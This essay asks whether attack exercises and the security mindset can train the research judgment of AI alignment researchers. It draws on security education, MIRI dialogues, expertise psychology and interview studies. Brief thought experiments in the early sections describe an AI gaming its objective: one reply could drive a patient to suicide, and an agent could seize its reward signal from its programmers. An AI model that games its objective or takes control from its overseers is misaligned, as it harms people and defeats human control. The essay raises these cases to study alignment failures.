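# Can attack exercises train the judgment of AI alignment researchers?

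## Attack exercises and why alignment researchers took an interest in them

An attack exercise is a structured task in which a learner tries to make a system, a design or an argument fail. Computer security teachers have relied on such exercises for decades. Students break into practice machines, contestants race to solve hacking puzzles, and companies pay specialists to attack the companies' own networks. Some AI alignment researchers have borrowed the idea. In builder/breaker exercises, they propose safety schemes and try to break them. In other exercises, they look for faults that colleagues have planted in a model. They hope this practice will also make them better at research.

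Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out when they don't. Alignment researchers often have to judge a scheme for a system more capable than any that exists, and sometimes building that system to test the scheme would create the risk the scheme is meant to remove. Most engineers don't have this problem. A car company, for example, can drive a test car into a wall and learn roughly what a real crash would do.

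So researchers argue about schemes on paper. An example appears in *AI Risk and the Security Mindset*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment. Someone had suggested that an AI would be safe if it only made good predictions and gave people text answers that it predicted would achieve their stated goals. Viliam Bur pointed out a flaw in this scheme without anyone having to build the system. If a patient asked for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, the system could reply that death is near and certain. The patient might then despair and commit suicide, which would get rid of the disease at no cost, so the system would count its answer as a complete success.

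How much of alignment research has to work this way is open to dispute. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), published on Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak assumed that future systems will largely be scaled-up versions of current ones. If so, researchers can develop and evaluate safety techniques on existing models, and Barak doubted that an approach with no signs of working today would succeed later. If he is right, alignment researchers get more feedback than the car comparison suggests. They still have to choose which experiments to run on today's models and guess whether the results will hold in stronger ones. Skill at choosing questions and experiments, and at telling promising approaches from flawed ones, is called research judgment or research taste.

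### A car, a last name and some definitions

In a blog post for the University of Washington's *Security Review* (2008), a student describes collecting her car from a Toyota service center by giving the attendant her last name. Whoever designed the pickup desk was presumably thinking of customers in a hurry, and it works very well for them. A thief would notice that the attendant will hand over a car to anyone who knows the surname of a customer whose car is there.

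The student was doing adversarial thinking, a term that writers on security education use loosely. Hamman and Hopkinson (2016), in *Teaching Adversarial Thinking for Cybersecurity*, found no commonly accepted definition. Many writers just meant thinking like a hacker, which doesn't explain what is special about the way hackers think. Young and Krishnamurthi (2021), in *Early Post-Secondary Student Performance of Adversarial Thinking*, added that this definition is circular if a hacker is defined as someone who thinks adversarially. They preferred the wording in *Cybersecurity Curricula 2017*, a set of teaching guidelines from the Association for Computing Machinery and related bodies, which describes thinking that "considers the potential actions of the opposing force working against the desired result". They objected only that it doesn't specify who desires the result, and their answer was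 the builder. Adversarial thinking, then, means considering what an opposing force could do to defeat the result a builder intends. A person can do this without attacking anything, and can do it at some times and not others.

The security mindset is a standing habit of noticing how someone could make things fail, whether or not anyone has asked. Some security professionals say they have it. The best-known description is by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who wrote in *The Security Mindset* (2008) that good security people can't walk into a store without noticing how they might shoplift. He also retold the story of the car. He was impressed that the student noticed the pickup desk and questioned it, and he attributed the details of liability and insurance to domain expertise. Readers objected in the comments that any good engineer thinks about failure. One commenter, Pat Cahalan, answered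 that engineers mostly study failures nobody intended, such as a flood that changes the soil under a building, while security people study failures that an intelligent opponent causes on purpose.

In an exercise, the red team attacks or deceives, and the blue team defends or detects. In a capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, players solve security challenges and prove each solution by recovering a hidden string, the flag. Unlike most arguments about future AI systems, the contest therefore has a ground truth, meaning a correct answer that anyone can know independently of what players and judges think.

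### From tiger teams to a course

Organized attacks on computers began as a way to learn about the systems being attacked. In the 1970s the US government sent groups of specialists, called "tiger teams", to break into its own systems. The name came from aerospace, where engineers had used it in the 1960s for specialists who tracked down every possible source of failure in a spacecraft. In *Security Test and Evaluation Tools*, Hollingworth, Glaseman and Hopwood (1974) called the teams' methods "quite primitive" because they consisted mainly of people searching through a system's source materials by hand.

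In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) looked back on their attack on Multics, which succeeded with crude methods even though Multics was then the most secure operating system the industry offered. The Air Force had asked the manufacturer, Honeywell, for security improvements, and Honeywell had declined because it said Multics was already secure enough. The attack was meant to provide evidence that it wasn't. The team planted a trap door, a concealed way in, on the development system at MIT, and Honeywell unknowingly shipped it to a computer at the Pentagon. The Air Force published a report in 1974 that hinted at the trap door, but nobody found it until about a year later, during an intensive audit at a General Motors site.

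Interest shifted from attacks to the people who make them with the arrival of a norm about whose security claims to believe. Charles Babbage had remarked in 1864 that everyone even moderately acquainted with deciphering thinks he can construct a cipher nobody else can read. Schneier, in *Schneier's Law*, quoted his own version from 2006: anyone can invent a security system that he himself cannot break, so a designer who vouches for a system should first "show me what you've broken". A designer's failure to break his own system is weak evidence that it is secure, because the same blind spot may have caused the flaw and kept him from seeing it. His failure is stronger evidence if he has broken many similar systems.

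That norm would make sense even if nobody could learn the skill, because people with long records of breaking things may have been good at it all along. Schneier leaned towards this view. He had often wondered how much of the mindset is innate, and thought it far easier to teach someone cryptography or safecracking than to teach the mindset. Yet in *The Ethics of Vulnerability Research* he also insisted that people who have the mindset must train it by finding vulnerabilities "again and again and again". Both statements can be true if practice improves people who already have the aptitude, which is a narrower claim than saying that practice creates the aptitude. He cited his professional experience but no measurements. In 2016 Hamman and Hopkinson were still quoting the computer scientist Fred Schneider, who said the answer to whether adversarial thinking can be taught was "neither known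 nor aggressively being sought".

Tadayoshi Kohno tried anyway, in an undergraduate security course at the University of Washington. The course prompted Schneier's essay, and the student with the Toyota was writing for its blog. In the University of Washington's *How to think like a security professional* (2007), Kohno told students to imagine an advertisement for a new product, the Miracle Foo. Most people first think that they would like one, but he wanted his students to wonder how somebody might subvert it. According to the University of Washington's *Example Security Review #4*, students had to write an article or a thoughtful comment each week for ten weeks, including at least one security review in each half of the course. They reviewed smart pill boxes, traffic lights, safe deposit boxes and their own dorms.

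Kohno argued that this was worth class time because some of the technology he taught would be out of date in ten years, while students could apply the mindset to whatever replaced it. Psychologists call this transfer, which means using a skill learned on one kind of task in a different kind of task. Schneier told his readers that they could see the results in the blog. The blog showed students finding weaknesses when the course required it, but the posts can't show whether the same students went on noticing weaknesses once the deadlines stopped. Kohno kept teaching the mindset, and it is still the first topic listed on the University of Washington's winter 2023 course page, *CSE 484 / CSE M 584*.

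Colin Percival, a programmer who works on security, disputed that the habit is so special. He replied to Schneier in *Security is Mathematics* that universities have for centuries trained people to question hidden assumptions by teaching them mathematics. If he is right, attack exercises are one of several ways to train the habit, and a fair test would compare them with a course in writing proofs.

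### How the idea reached alignment

MIRI took up Schneier's essay in 2013, about five years after it appeared. Its post with the disease example named the security mindset as a trait it looked for when hiring researchers. Later, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky adapted the norm about breaking things in *AI safety mindset*. He wrote that anyone who claims expertise in AI safety should have a record of pinpointing flaws in proposed solutions, preferably in a domain where one can demonstrate a flaw decisively, not just argue for it. His example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an agent that maximizes a reward signal. Hutter had pictured the programmers controlling the signal, but his student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent could get more reward by seizing control of it from them. Because Hutter had specified the design formally, nobody could reply that he had meant something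 else.

MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) gives the fullest statement of the argument. It is a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a security professional. Suppose a program takes one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2400 possible inputs, and 10^100 of them make it misbehave. A random input has a chance of about 1 in 10^2300 of causing trouble, so ordinary testing will almost certainly miss the fault, but an attacker who understands the program may find it directly. Coral considers the attacker's search essential and the hostility secondary. The argument therefore extends to AI, because a system that searches hard for ways to score well may also find the rare case its designers never imagined, even without malice. How far the analogy between security and alignment holds is a separate question.

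Coral then splits the security mindset in two. "Ordinary paranoia" is imagining attacks and blocking them. The harder part, which Amber suggests calling "deep security", is distrusting one's own assumptions and designing so as to need fewer of them. Coral's example is a file of passwords. An ordinary paranoid hides the file in a protected part of the disk, then encrypts it, and then has to hide the key. More keys in more places add little, because an attacker who can read the disk directly can probably read them all. The deeper solution is to stop storing passwords, so that security no longer depends on nobody ever reading the file. The computer keeps only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password and very hard to reverse. At login, it hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash.

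Amber suspects that the difference is only in how clever the ideas are. Coral concedes that the categories are fuzzy but maintains that they reflect two kinds of thinking. The disagreement matters for designing exercises, because if Amber is right, more practice at attacking should keep improving the same skill, but if Coral is right, it may produce people who are very good at the easier kind of thinking. In *Security Mindset*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, abramdemski sided with Coral, arguing that someone could go on finding and patching holes in a design forever, and that building a tight argument that a system is secure takes a different mindset from finding holes in it.

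Amber also asks how to train ordinary paranoia and deep security. For ordinary paranoia, Coral points to existing methods, such as classes that attack everyday systems, and an exam that asked for the first 100 digits of pi, so that students had to find a way to cheat. For deep security, Coral improvises, and suggests writing down the story of why the system is safe in neutral, factual terms, then asking whether you believe each statement. "Nobody can guess the password" isn't good enough, because it only restates the hope. It would be better to say that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy and that no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. (Fifty bits means about 10^15 equally likely passwords, so a trillion guesses would find a given one about one time in a thousand.) Coral says this might train deep security ("Maaaybe?"), but is "wildly guessing". In the sequel, *Security Mindset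 and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral adds that neither skill necessarily goes with general intelligence or programming ability. So the dialogues that made the security mindset a common reference point in alignment contain known exercises for ordinary paranoia, which Yudkowsky thought easier, but only a guess about how to train deep security, which he thought alignment needed most.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

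The claim that attack exercises work may mean only that people get better at the exercises they practice. Someone who has solved forty web-hacking puzzles will probably solve the next one faster. Scores from before and after practice can show this improvement, which would be unsurprising.

Showing that exercises improve attacking in general would require evidence that puzzle players also do better on unfamiliar targets, such as a voting machine or the pickup desk at a car dealership, and that they start looking for weaknesses without a prompt. Contest players know there is a weakness to find, but nobody had told the student at the dealership that there was one.

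Alignment researchers want a third thing, better research judgment, and a person could become an excellent attacker without getting it. An attacker needs to find only one way to make a scheme fail, but a researcher also has to recognize which scheme deserves another year of work despite its known holes, and choose the experiment that would show whether those holes are fatal. If ten of a hundred proposals are worth pursuing, someone who rejects them all is right ninety times but misses every good one. MIRI saw this danger early, and the post in which it praised the security mindset also warned against being "infinitely skeptical". An exercise that rewards only breaking schemes could push people toward that kind of skepticism. Testing this would require giving participants both sound and flawed proposals, with the right answers established independently of the judges' opinion, and comparing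 the participants with colleagues who had spent the same hours doing something else.

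## When practice produces reliable intuition: the psychology of expertise

An experienced researcher may read a proposal and feel within a minute that it won't work, long before she can explain why. Psychologists have spent decades trying to determine when such feelings are reliable and when they are worthless, mostly by studying people in other jobs, such as fire commanders and stockbrokers.

Researchers who admire expert intuition and those who distrust it can both accept Herbert Simon's account of where reliable intuition comes from. A cue in the situation calls up information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. Intuition, Simon wrote, is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A small child can tell a dog from a cat this way without being able to say how. Chess masters find good moves the same way, without working through every possibility. Simon and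 William Chase estimated that masters can recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, which take strong players about ten years of serious play to learn.

### Fire commanders and clinical psychologists

Kahneman and Klein had studied professionals' intuitions from opposing perspectives. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to work out where they disagreed and were surprised to find that they agreed on most things.

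In the 1980s Gary Klein and his colleagues studied how skilled fire commanders choose a course of action when they have no time to compare alternatives. The commanders usually thought of only one option, not the two the researchers had expected. They imagined carrying it out, and changed or replaced it if it wouldn't work. Other researchers in this tradition interviewed neonatal intensive care nurses who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't at first describe how they did it, but they identified a range of cues when the interviewers took them through particular cases. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers later turned the cues into a course for new nurses, so at least some of what experts can't explain on their own can be taught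 once someone has helped them describe it.

Daniel Kahneman's tradition began with a 1954 book by Paul Meehl. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the forecasts of human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas, and the formulas were more accurate in almost every case. In a later review of 136 such comparisons, the formulas did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and there was no difference in the rest. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments, and on new patients the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. The only plausible explanation Kahneman and Klein could see was that people are inconsistent and may judge the same case differently on different days.

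Kahneman had experienced the problem himself as a psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he got to know each one and could predict their performance, but statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. He still felt just as sure about each new candidate, and he called this feeling the illusion of validity.

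The two men concluded that both traditions were right about the people they had studied. Skilled intuition requires environment validity and a chance to learn the cues, and fire commanders have both. Environment validity is how reliably the cues a person can see predict the outcome the person is judging. A burning building very probably gives some sign before it collapses, but a stock probably gives no public sign before it rises, because traders would already have acted on the sign and pushed the price up. Learning the cues takes long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Validity doesn't require certainty. A good poker player loses plenty of hands, but the better bet wins more often, and over many hands a player can learn to recognize it.

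Practice can't help if the environment has no validity. Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, published in 2005, found that they were no better at long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attributed this to the task, since large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast decades ahead.

People can't tell from the inside whether their intuition is reliable. Correct intuitions and bad guesses both come to mind as a single answer, and Kahneman and Klein know of no subjective marker that separates them. Confidence often depends on how consistent the information is, which has little to do with how good it is. Someone who hears the same weak rumor from four friends has a very consistent story based on weak evidence. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise anyone evaluating an intuition to ignore how sure the expert feels, and to ask instead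 whether the environment is predictable and what chance the expert has had to learn it.

Practice can produce reliable intuition for some tasks in a job and not for others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Auditors, for example, may be very good with hard data such as accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud, where somebody is trying to mislead them. Kahneman and Klein differed a little over how dangerous this is. Klein had mostly met people like weather forecasters and engineers, who tend to refuse to make judgments outside their competence. Kahneman had in mind financiers and intelligence analysts, who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments and carry that confidence over to long-term ones, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous.

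### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

Robin Hogarth pointed out that feedback can be misleading as well as absent, and called environments where it misleads "wicked". His best example, which Kahneman and Klein retell, is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected many of them. His examinations were killing people, but the feedback he got was clear and plentiful, and every case made him more confident in his intuition.

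Hogarth calls the opposite of a "wicked" environment "kind". In *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), David Didau quotes Hogarth's contrast between a meteorologist, who soon learns whether it rained, and an emergency room physician, whose feedback is much poorer.

Later, Hogarth and colleagues (2015) distinguished kind from wicked environments by comparing the setting where people learn something with the setting where they use it. The environment is kind if the two settings match and wicked if they don't. They give the example of a personnel manager who uses a test to select job candidates. She can see how the people she hired turned out, but not how the people she rejected would have done, so she may badly misjudge the test even though everything she observes is true. This version of the idea is more useful for thinking about exercises, because an exercise is a learning setting built on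 purpose. Its feedback can be accurate about the exercise and still mislead the learner about the job.

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that psychologists disagreed about experts because they had studied different tasks. Those who studied decisions had mostly examined fields concerned with behavior, such as clinical psychology, while those who studied thinking had preferred fields with static subject matter, such as physics. He sorted professions by the evidence on their performance. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, mathematicians and insurance analysts showed expertise. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly despite their experience. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists, as we would expect if expertise is fractionated.

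Mathematicians work on new problems and still develop expertise, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train research judgment. But mathematicians can check their proofs, while the people on the list of poor performers mostly make predictions about other people, and many of them learn late or never whether they were right.

### What the violinists did differently

The conditions so far concern the learner's environment. The psychologist Anders Ericsson spent his career studying what the learner should do in it. In an early experiment, he and his colleagues had a college student practice memorizing random digits. After more than 200 hours, the student could repeat 79 digits instead of the usual 7. Ericsson then looked outside the laboratory for people whose practice was similarly effective, and found them at a music academy. In 1993 he, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer reported that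 the best violinists there had practiced alone for an average of more than 10,000 hours by the age of 20, compared with about 7,800 for the good violinists and about 4,600 for the least accomplished group.

Malcolm Gladwell made the number of hours famous, but Ericsson cared more about how the students spent them, which he called deliberate practice. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) describes how it works. A qualified teacher listens to the student and picks something she can improve before the next lesson. The teacher explains the goal clearly enough for her to keep it in mind, which for a musician means imagining how the passage should sound. The teacher also suggests an exercise for reaching that goal. The student tries it alone, compares the sound with the one she imagined, works out what went wrong and tries again. A week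 later she plays for the teacher, who points out differences she still can't hear and decides whether she is ready for something harder.

The student gets feedback by hearing each attempt as she makes it, and once a week her teacher corrects what she has misheard. Without the weekly correction, she could practice a mistake for months. Ericsson later used "purposeful practice" for people who work towards specific goals without such a teacher, and "naïve practice" for people who just do the activity a lot. Most professionals at work are doing naïve practice.

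### How much does practice explain?

Ericsson and his co-authors claimed in 1993 that differences in practice largely account for differences in performance. Macnamara and colleagues (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, tested this with a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of many studies. They gathered 88 studies that related the amount of practice people had accumulated to how well they performed. For each field they worked out the share of the variance in performance that practice explained, which is the square of the correlation between the two. If the share were 100%, anyone who knew how long each person had practiced could rank them all perfectly. In *Corrigendum* (2018), Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald amended the figures, which changed them only slightly. The table gives the original figures beside the corrected ones, which come from Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald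 (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*

| Field | Results combined in 2014 | People | Variance explained, 2014 | Variance explained, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 11 | 1,291 | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 28 | 1,259 | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 60 | 2,633 | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 51 | 5,631 | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | 7 | 321 | under 1% | 1% |
| All fields | 157 | 11,135 | 12% | 14% |

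The figure for professions is weak evidence against training professionals, because it rests on only seven results from 321 people, who were computer programmers, military pilots, soccer referees and insurance sellers. Macnamara and colleagues suggested that deliberate practice may be less well defined in such work, and that people may have started with different amounts of knowledge. Sorting the activities by how predictable they are was more informative. In the 2014 figures, practice explained 24% of the variance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. Macnamara and colleagues had forecast that pattern, which roughly fits Kahneman and Klein's first condition.

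Ericsson objected that most of the studies hadn't measured deliberate practice. Some counted the hours nursing students spent at lectures, and one counted the hours athletes spent watching their sport on television. Ericsson and Harwell applied stricter criteria to the 88 studies and kept 14, in which practice explained 29% of the variance in performance. The figure rose to 61% after they corrected for errors in people's recall of their practice hours and in the tests of performance.

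Hambrick and colleagues were unconvinced. They pointed out that in an earlier commentary Ericsson had rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including some of his own that he had previously cited as support for his theory. They also thought the correction assumed unusually unreliable memories. If people's estimates of their practice are as reliable as Ericsson's earlier papers had said, the 61% falls to about 46%. Within the 14 studies, practice with a teacher did not predict performance significantly better than practice without one, although Ericsson considered the teacher essential. A separate re-analysis by Miller and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 for deliberate practice and 0.21 for other kinds, but Hambrick and colleagues objected that Miller's team hadn't followed its own rules for classifying practice.

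The dispute matters less for training than it seems to, because all these percentages concern differences between people, and a course designer wants to know whether the same person gets better. Hambrick and colleagues say that training can produce massive improvements in a person even where it explains little of the difference between people. If everyone in a class doubles their score, practice has worked very well but explains none of the remaining gaps. Macnamara and colleagues also left out experiments that compared a trained group with an untrained one, so their figures can't show whether a course works. The figures do give reason not to expect equal results from equal hours. In one study of chess players, the practice needed to reach master level ranged from about 3,000 hours to more than 23,000.

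Ericsson's strict definition of deliberate practice poses a different problem for new fields. It requires a teacher who knows which exercises work, and music teachers have had several centuries to learn this, far longer than anyone in a new field.

### Training judgment when the answers come late

A violinist hears a wrong note at once, but a forecaster may wait months to learn whether she was right, and an officer who decides how to treat a village may never learn what would have happened otherwise. Researchers have tried to train the judgment of both forecasters and officers, using different substitutes for the immediate feedback they lack.

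The forecasting experiment is the stronger of the two. Between 2011 and 2015, US intelligence agencies sponsored a series of tournaments in which university teams forecast political and economic events. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes how one team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its volunteers to a training course or to no training. The course took less than an hour and taught people to ask how often similar events had happened, to average independent estimates, to use statistical models where they existed and to watch for common biases. The volunteers then estimated probabilities for 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date, and could revise their estimates until the question closed.

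The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a person gave and what happened, so lower is better. Suppose someone gives an event an 80% chance of happening, and so a 20% chance of not happening. If it happens, both probabilities are off by 0.2, and the score is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. A 50% forecast scores 0.5 whatever happens, and a forecast that is certain and wrong scores 2. In the first year the untrained group averaged 0.42 and the trained groups 0.38. The trained forecasters did better every year, by 6% to 12%.

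That gain is modest, but it lasted remarkably long for an hour's work, and random assignment makes other explanations unlikely. In the first year, one trained group got lessons on probability, while another got scenario training, which taught people to question their views and assumptions and to imagine the best and worst cases. The two groups improved by almost the same amount. This bears directly on attack exercises, because it shows that a short lesson in doubting one's own forecasts can improve accuracy, at least for volunteers like these, two thirds of whom had some graduate education in the later years of the study.

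The effect of practice was less certain. Both groups became more accurate over a season, and people who forecast more often on each question did better. But participants chose how often to forecast, and the keenest may have been better anyway. Having taken part in an earlier year made no significant difference by itself. In the second year, untrained veterans and untrained newcomers both scored 0.39.

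The tournaments gave participants slow feedback, but on a great many questions. Participants also received rules from earlier research in advance, so they didn't have to discover them from their own results. The shorter forecasting horizon seems to have helped as well. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2015) analyzed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants over two years and found that individual skill was surprisingly consistent, which luck would not produce. Political events apparently offer some valid cues over months, even if they offer none over decades.

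The military has long trained judgment with tactical decision games, in which officers read about a situation, draft orders and have experts debate them. Biggs and Anderson (2025), in *Using Tactical Decision Games*, note that the evaluation is often qualitative, which makes structured feedback difficult. ShadowBox is a training method that avoids this difficulty. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, invented it to prepare firefighters for events too rare to learn from, such as terrorist attacks. The trainee reads a scenario that stops at several points. At each stop, the trainee ranks a few options, which may be actions, goals or pieces of information to look for, and writes down the reasons. The trainee then sees how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why, and writes down what the experts noticed that the trainee had missed.

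Klein and Borders (2016), in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, tested the method on US Marines, using scenarios about encounters with civilians. In an exercise that took about three hours, 29 Marines saw the experts' answers after each decision, and 31 worked through the same scenarios without seeing them. The Marines who saw the answers matched the expert panel's top choice 46% of the time at the start and 59% by the last scenario, when the other group matched it 44% of the time. In a second test, which had no comparison group, 30 army lieutenants worked alone on tablets for an average of 47 minutes, and their agreement with the experts rose from 48% to 58%.

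The experts' opinions take the place of ground truth here, so the choice of experts matters a great deal. In the Marine study, Klein and Borders began with eight experts and dropped five whose answers didn't fit the approach the course was meant to teach, which was to gain civilians' trust. There was a reason to drop them, since they had extensive combat experience overseas but little experience working cooperatively with civilians. Still, the designers decided what counted as a good answer and then picked the experts who gave it. The Marines learned to agree with the remaining three, but Klein and Borders acknowledge that they don't know whether this improves performance on the job. Both also work for companies connected with the method, which is another reason to want an outside test.

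ShadowBox may still be worth using where nothing better exists. It has experts write down their reasons, which a learner can examine even when nobody can score the answer. But if the experts share a mistake, the learner will adopt it and score higher for doing so.

### What an exercise would need

Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that skill in making decisions is real but develops only under conditions that one can specify. For someone designing an exercise to train judgment, the work above suggests these:

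- The cases contain cues that really predict the right answer, even if nobody can name them yet.
- Learners find out soon after each judgment whether they were right, as contest players do when they recover a flag, and what they find out is correct.
- There are many cases, and they vary as much as the cases on the job do, including some in which the obvious answer is wrong.
- Someone can adjust the difficulty, so that learners keep working on things they can't quite do.
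- Afterwards, the learners and a comparison group take a test of transfer.

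## What security professionals say about how they learned to think like attackers

Many people think like attackers for a living, so one way to find out how the skill develops is to ask them. Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023), in *The security mindset*, interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals and looked for recurring themes in their answers. Some employers already wanted to hire people with a security mindset, and some teachers were trying to cultivate it, but it had no agreed definition and researchers knew little about where it came from.

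The interviews suggested that the mindset has three connected parts. Monitoring means watching for anything odd that might matter for security, investigating means looking into an oddity to see whether there is a flaw behind it, and evaluating means working out how much the flaw matters in a larger context. The student who collected her car from Toyota was monitoring when she noticed that the attendant had asked only for a surname. She would have been investigating if she had gone back with a friend and tried the friend's surname. To evaluate the flaw, she would have needed to know how often thieves try this and who pays when a car disappears. Schneier attributed that kind of knowledge to domain expertise, but Schoenmakers and colleagues count evaluating as part of the mindset.

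Contest players get a lot of practice at investigating but little at monitoring, because they already know there is a weakness to find. They practice evaluating only if the exercise includes flaws that don't matter much and rewards players for saying so. Of the three parts, evaluating is the closest to the research judgment that alignment researchers want.

Schoenmakers and colleagues also report that the three parts develop in different ways. If so, Schneier's doubt about whether anyone can teach the mindset may be justified for one part but not another. A course might teach people how to investigate an anomaly without giving them the habit of noticing anomalies in everyday life.

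The interviewees mostly spoke well of the mindset, but they also said it strained their mental health, caused tension at work and damaged personal relationships. Earlier writers on the subject hadn't mentioned these problems. It's hard to say how much the mindset contributes to them, since security jobs can be stressful for other reasons, and telling colleagues that their work is unsafe may annoy them regardless of mindset. Still, a teacher who wants students to keep looking for weaknesses after the course ends should take these problems seriously, because students may not be able to stop outside work.

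The researchers gave people a minimal description of the security mindset, drawn from existing literature, and interviewed those who strongly identified with it. This is somewhat circular, because people chosen for recognizing themselves in a description will probably describe themselves in similar terms. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what the mindset involves, for people who think they have it, than of whether it is a distinct trait or makes anyone better at the job.

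Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, funded the study and also funds training for AI safety researchers. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Chaver, a staff member writing in a personal capacity, has since argued that more people should do security work for AI, such as keeping models confidential and designing ways to use AI labor that nobody can fully trust. The funder therefore had a practical interest in the subject. That is a reason to want similar results from a group with other funding, though not a reason to think that the researchers misreported their interviews.

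### Hackers and testers

For *Hackers vs. Testers* (2018), Votipka, Stevens and colleagues interviewed a total of 25 software testers and white-hat hackers about how they find vulnerabilities and how they learned to. Testers usually check a program before its release, while white-hat hackers, who attack systems with permission, usually examine it afterwards, often for a reward called a bug bounty.

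Hackers and testers described much the same process, though one might expect them to work differently if hackers had a special way of thinking. Both groups gather information about the program and work out how it operates. They identify the places where an outsider can interact with it, which security people call the attack surface, and try things there. Then they have to recognize when something they have seen is a vulnerability.

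Hackers and testers got different results largely because they had different experience, and so knew different things about security. Hackers had typically come across many kinds of vulnerability, because they had worked on a variety of programs, done hacking exercises and read other people's bug reports. Testers had learned mostly from the products they were paid to test.

Suppose a web page crashes when somebody types the name O'Brien into a form. A tester who has never seen an attack on a database may report a problem with apostrophes, and a programmer will fix it only for names. A hacker may recognize that the page is passing the visitor's text to the database as part of a command, so a visitor could type his own command and read everybody's records. The tester and the hacker both thought the crash was worth reporting, but only the hacker had seen this sort of crash give an attacker access.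 Simon described this kind of recognition in chess masters.

On this account, an attack exercise could make someone a better attacker by showing them more kinds of bug, without changing their attitude to the world. That would make the skill easier to teach, because teachers know much more about passing on knowledge than about changing attitudes. But the skill would be less likely to transfer to AI alignment, because knowing many database bugs is of little use for judging a proposal for training a model.

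The interviews can't establish that exposure caused the difference, though. People who are good at finding bugs earn more bounties, which gives them more reason to continue, so they see more bugs. Exposure and skill probably each increase the other. To find out how much each effect matters, researchers would have to give some testers a wide range of bugs to study and others a narrow range for the same number of hours, then see who finds more bugs in an unfamiliar program.

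Votipka's dissertation, *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*, reviews the teaching methods of existing security exercises and develops a questionnaire to help teachers compare courses. The questionnaire measures self-efficacy, or how capable people believe they are of developing secure software. Self-efficacy matters because people who think a task is beyond them may not attempt it, but measuring it can't replace a test of skill, as Kahneman's misplaced faith in his officer assessments shows.

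*Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023) reports interviews with twelve security professionals about their assignments, thought processes and difficulties. It was meant to help people who build tools for automating security tests, because there are too few specialists to test all the software that needs it. Experts may describe their own work inaccurately. A toolmaker can check their accounts by seeing whether the resulting tool finds bugs, and a teacher who bases a course on the interviews needs some equivalent check.

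### Twenty students plan an app

Everyone interviewed in the studies described so far looked for flaws professionally. By contrast, Tahaei, Jenkins and colleagues (2021) interviewed 20 computer science students at a British university for *I Don't Know Too Much About It*. Half of the students had taken a security course. The researchers advertised for students willing to talk about software development and avoided any word connected with security or privacy, because they didn't want to attract students who were already interested in the subject or prompt participants to think about it.

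Early in the interview, each student imagined creating an app for discussions in class and wrote down its features. The researchers chose this app because it obviously needs some security, though nobody had told the students that. Most of the students thought of features like calendars, recorded lectures and assignment management. Only four mentioned security or privacy before the interviewer raised it.

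This comes closer than the professionals' recollections to showing whether people look for weaknesses unprompted. Three of the ten students who had taken a security course brought up security, as did one of the ten who hadn't, and he had worked in industry. That difference means very little with so few people. If security courses had no effect and chance decided which four students brought it up, at least three of the four would have taken a course about 29% of the time. One of the three was also writing a doctorate in cryptography, which teaches more about security than a course does.

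The test may be a little unfair to the students, since they were listing features and someone can care about security without thinking of it as a feature. Tahaei and colleagues suggest that coursework may be partly responsible, because students mostly get well-defined projects that rarely require security. They also didn't ask what the security courses had covered, so the result can't be used to judge attack exercises in particular. It does suggest that a student can pass a security course and still not think of security when planning something else.

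Other students didn't think about security because they considered it somebody else's job. One who had taken a security course said that a software engineer shouldn't care about anything outside the specification: "You are given a list, you just have to code it." Others assigned the job to the operating system or a separate security team. But one student thought that a developer should provide security wherever it applied, even if the customer hadn't asked for it. Practice at breaking things wouldn't necessarily change the first student's mind, since he may be able to find a flaw but not see why he should look for one.

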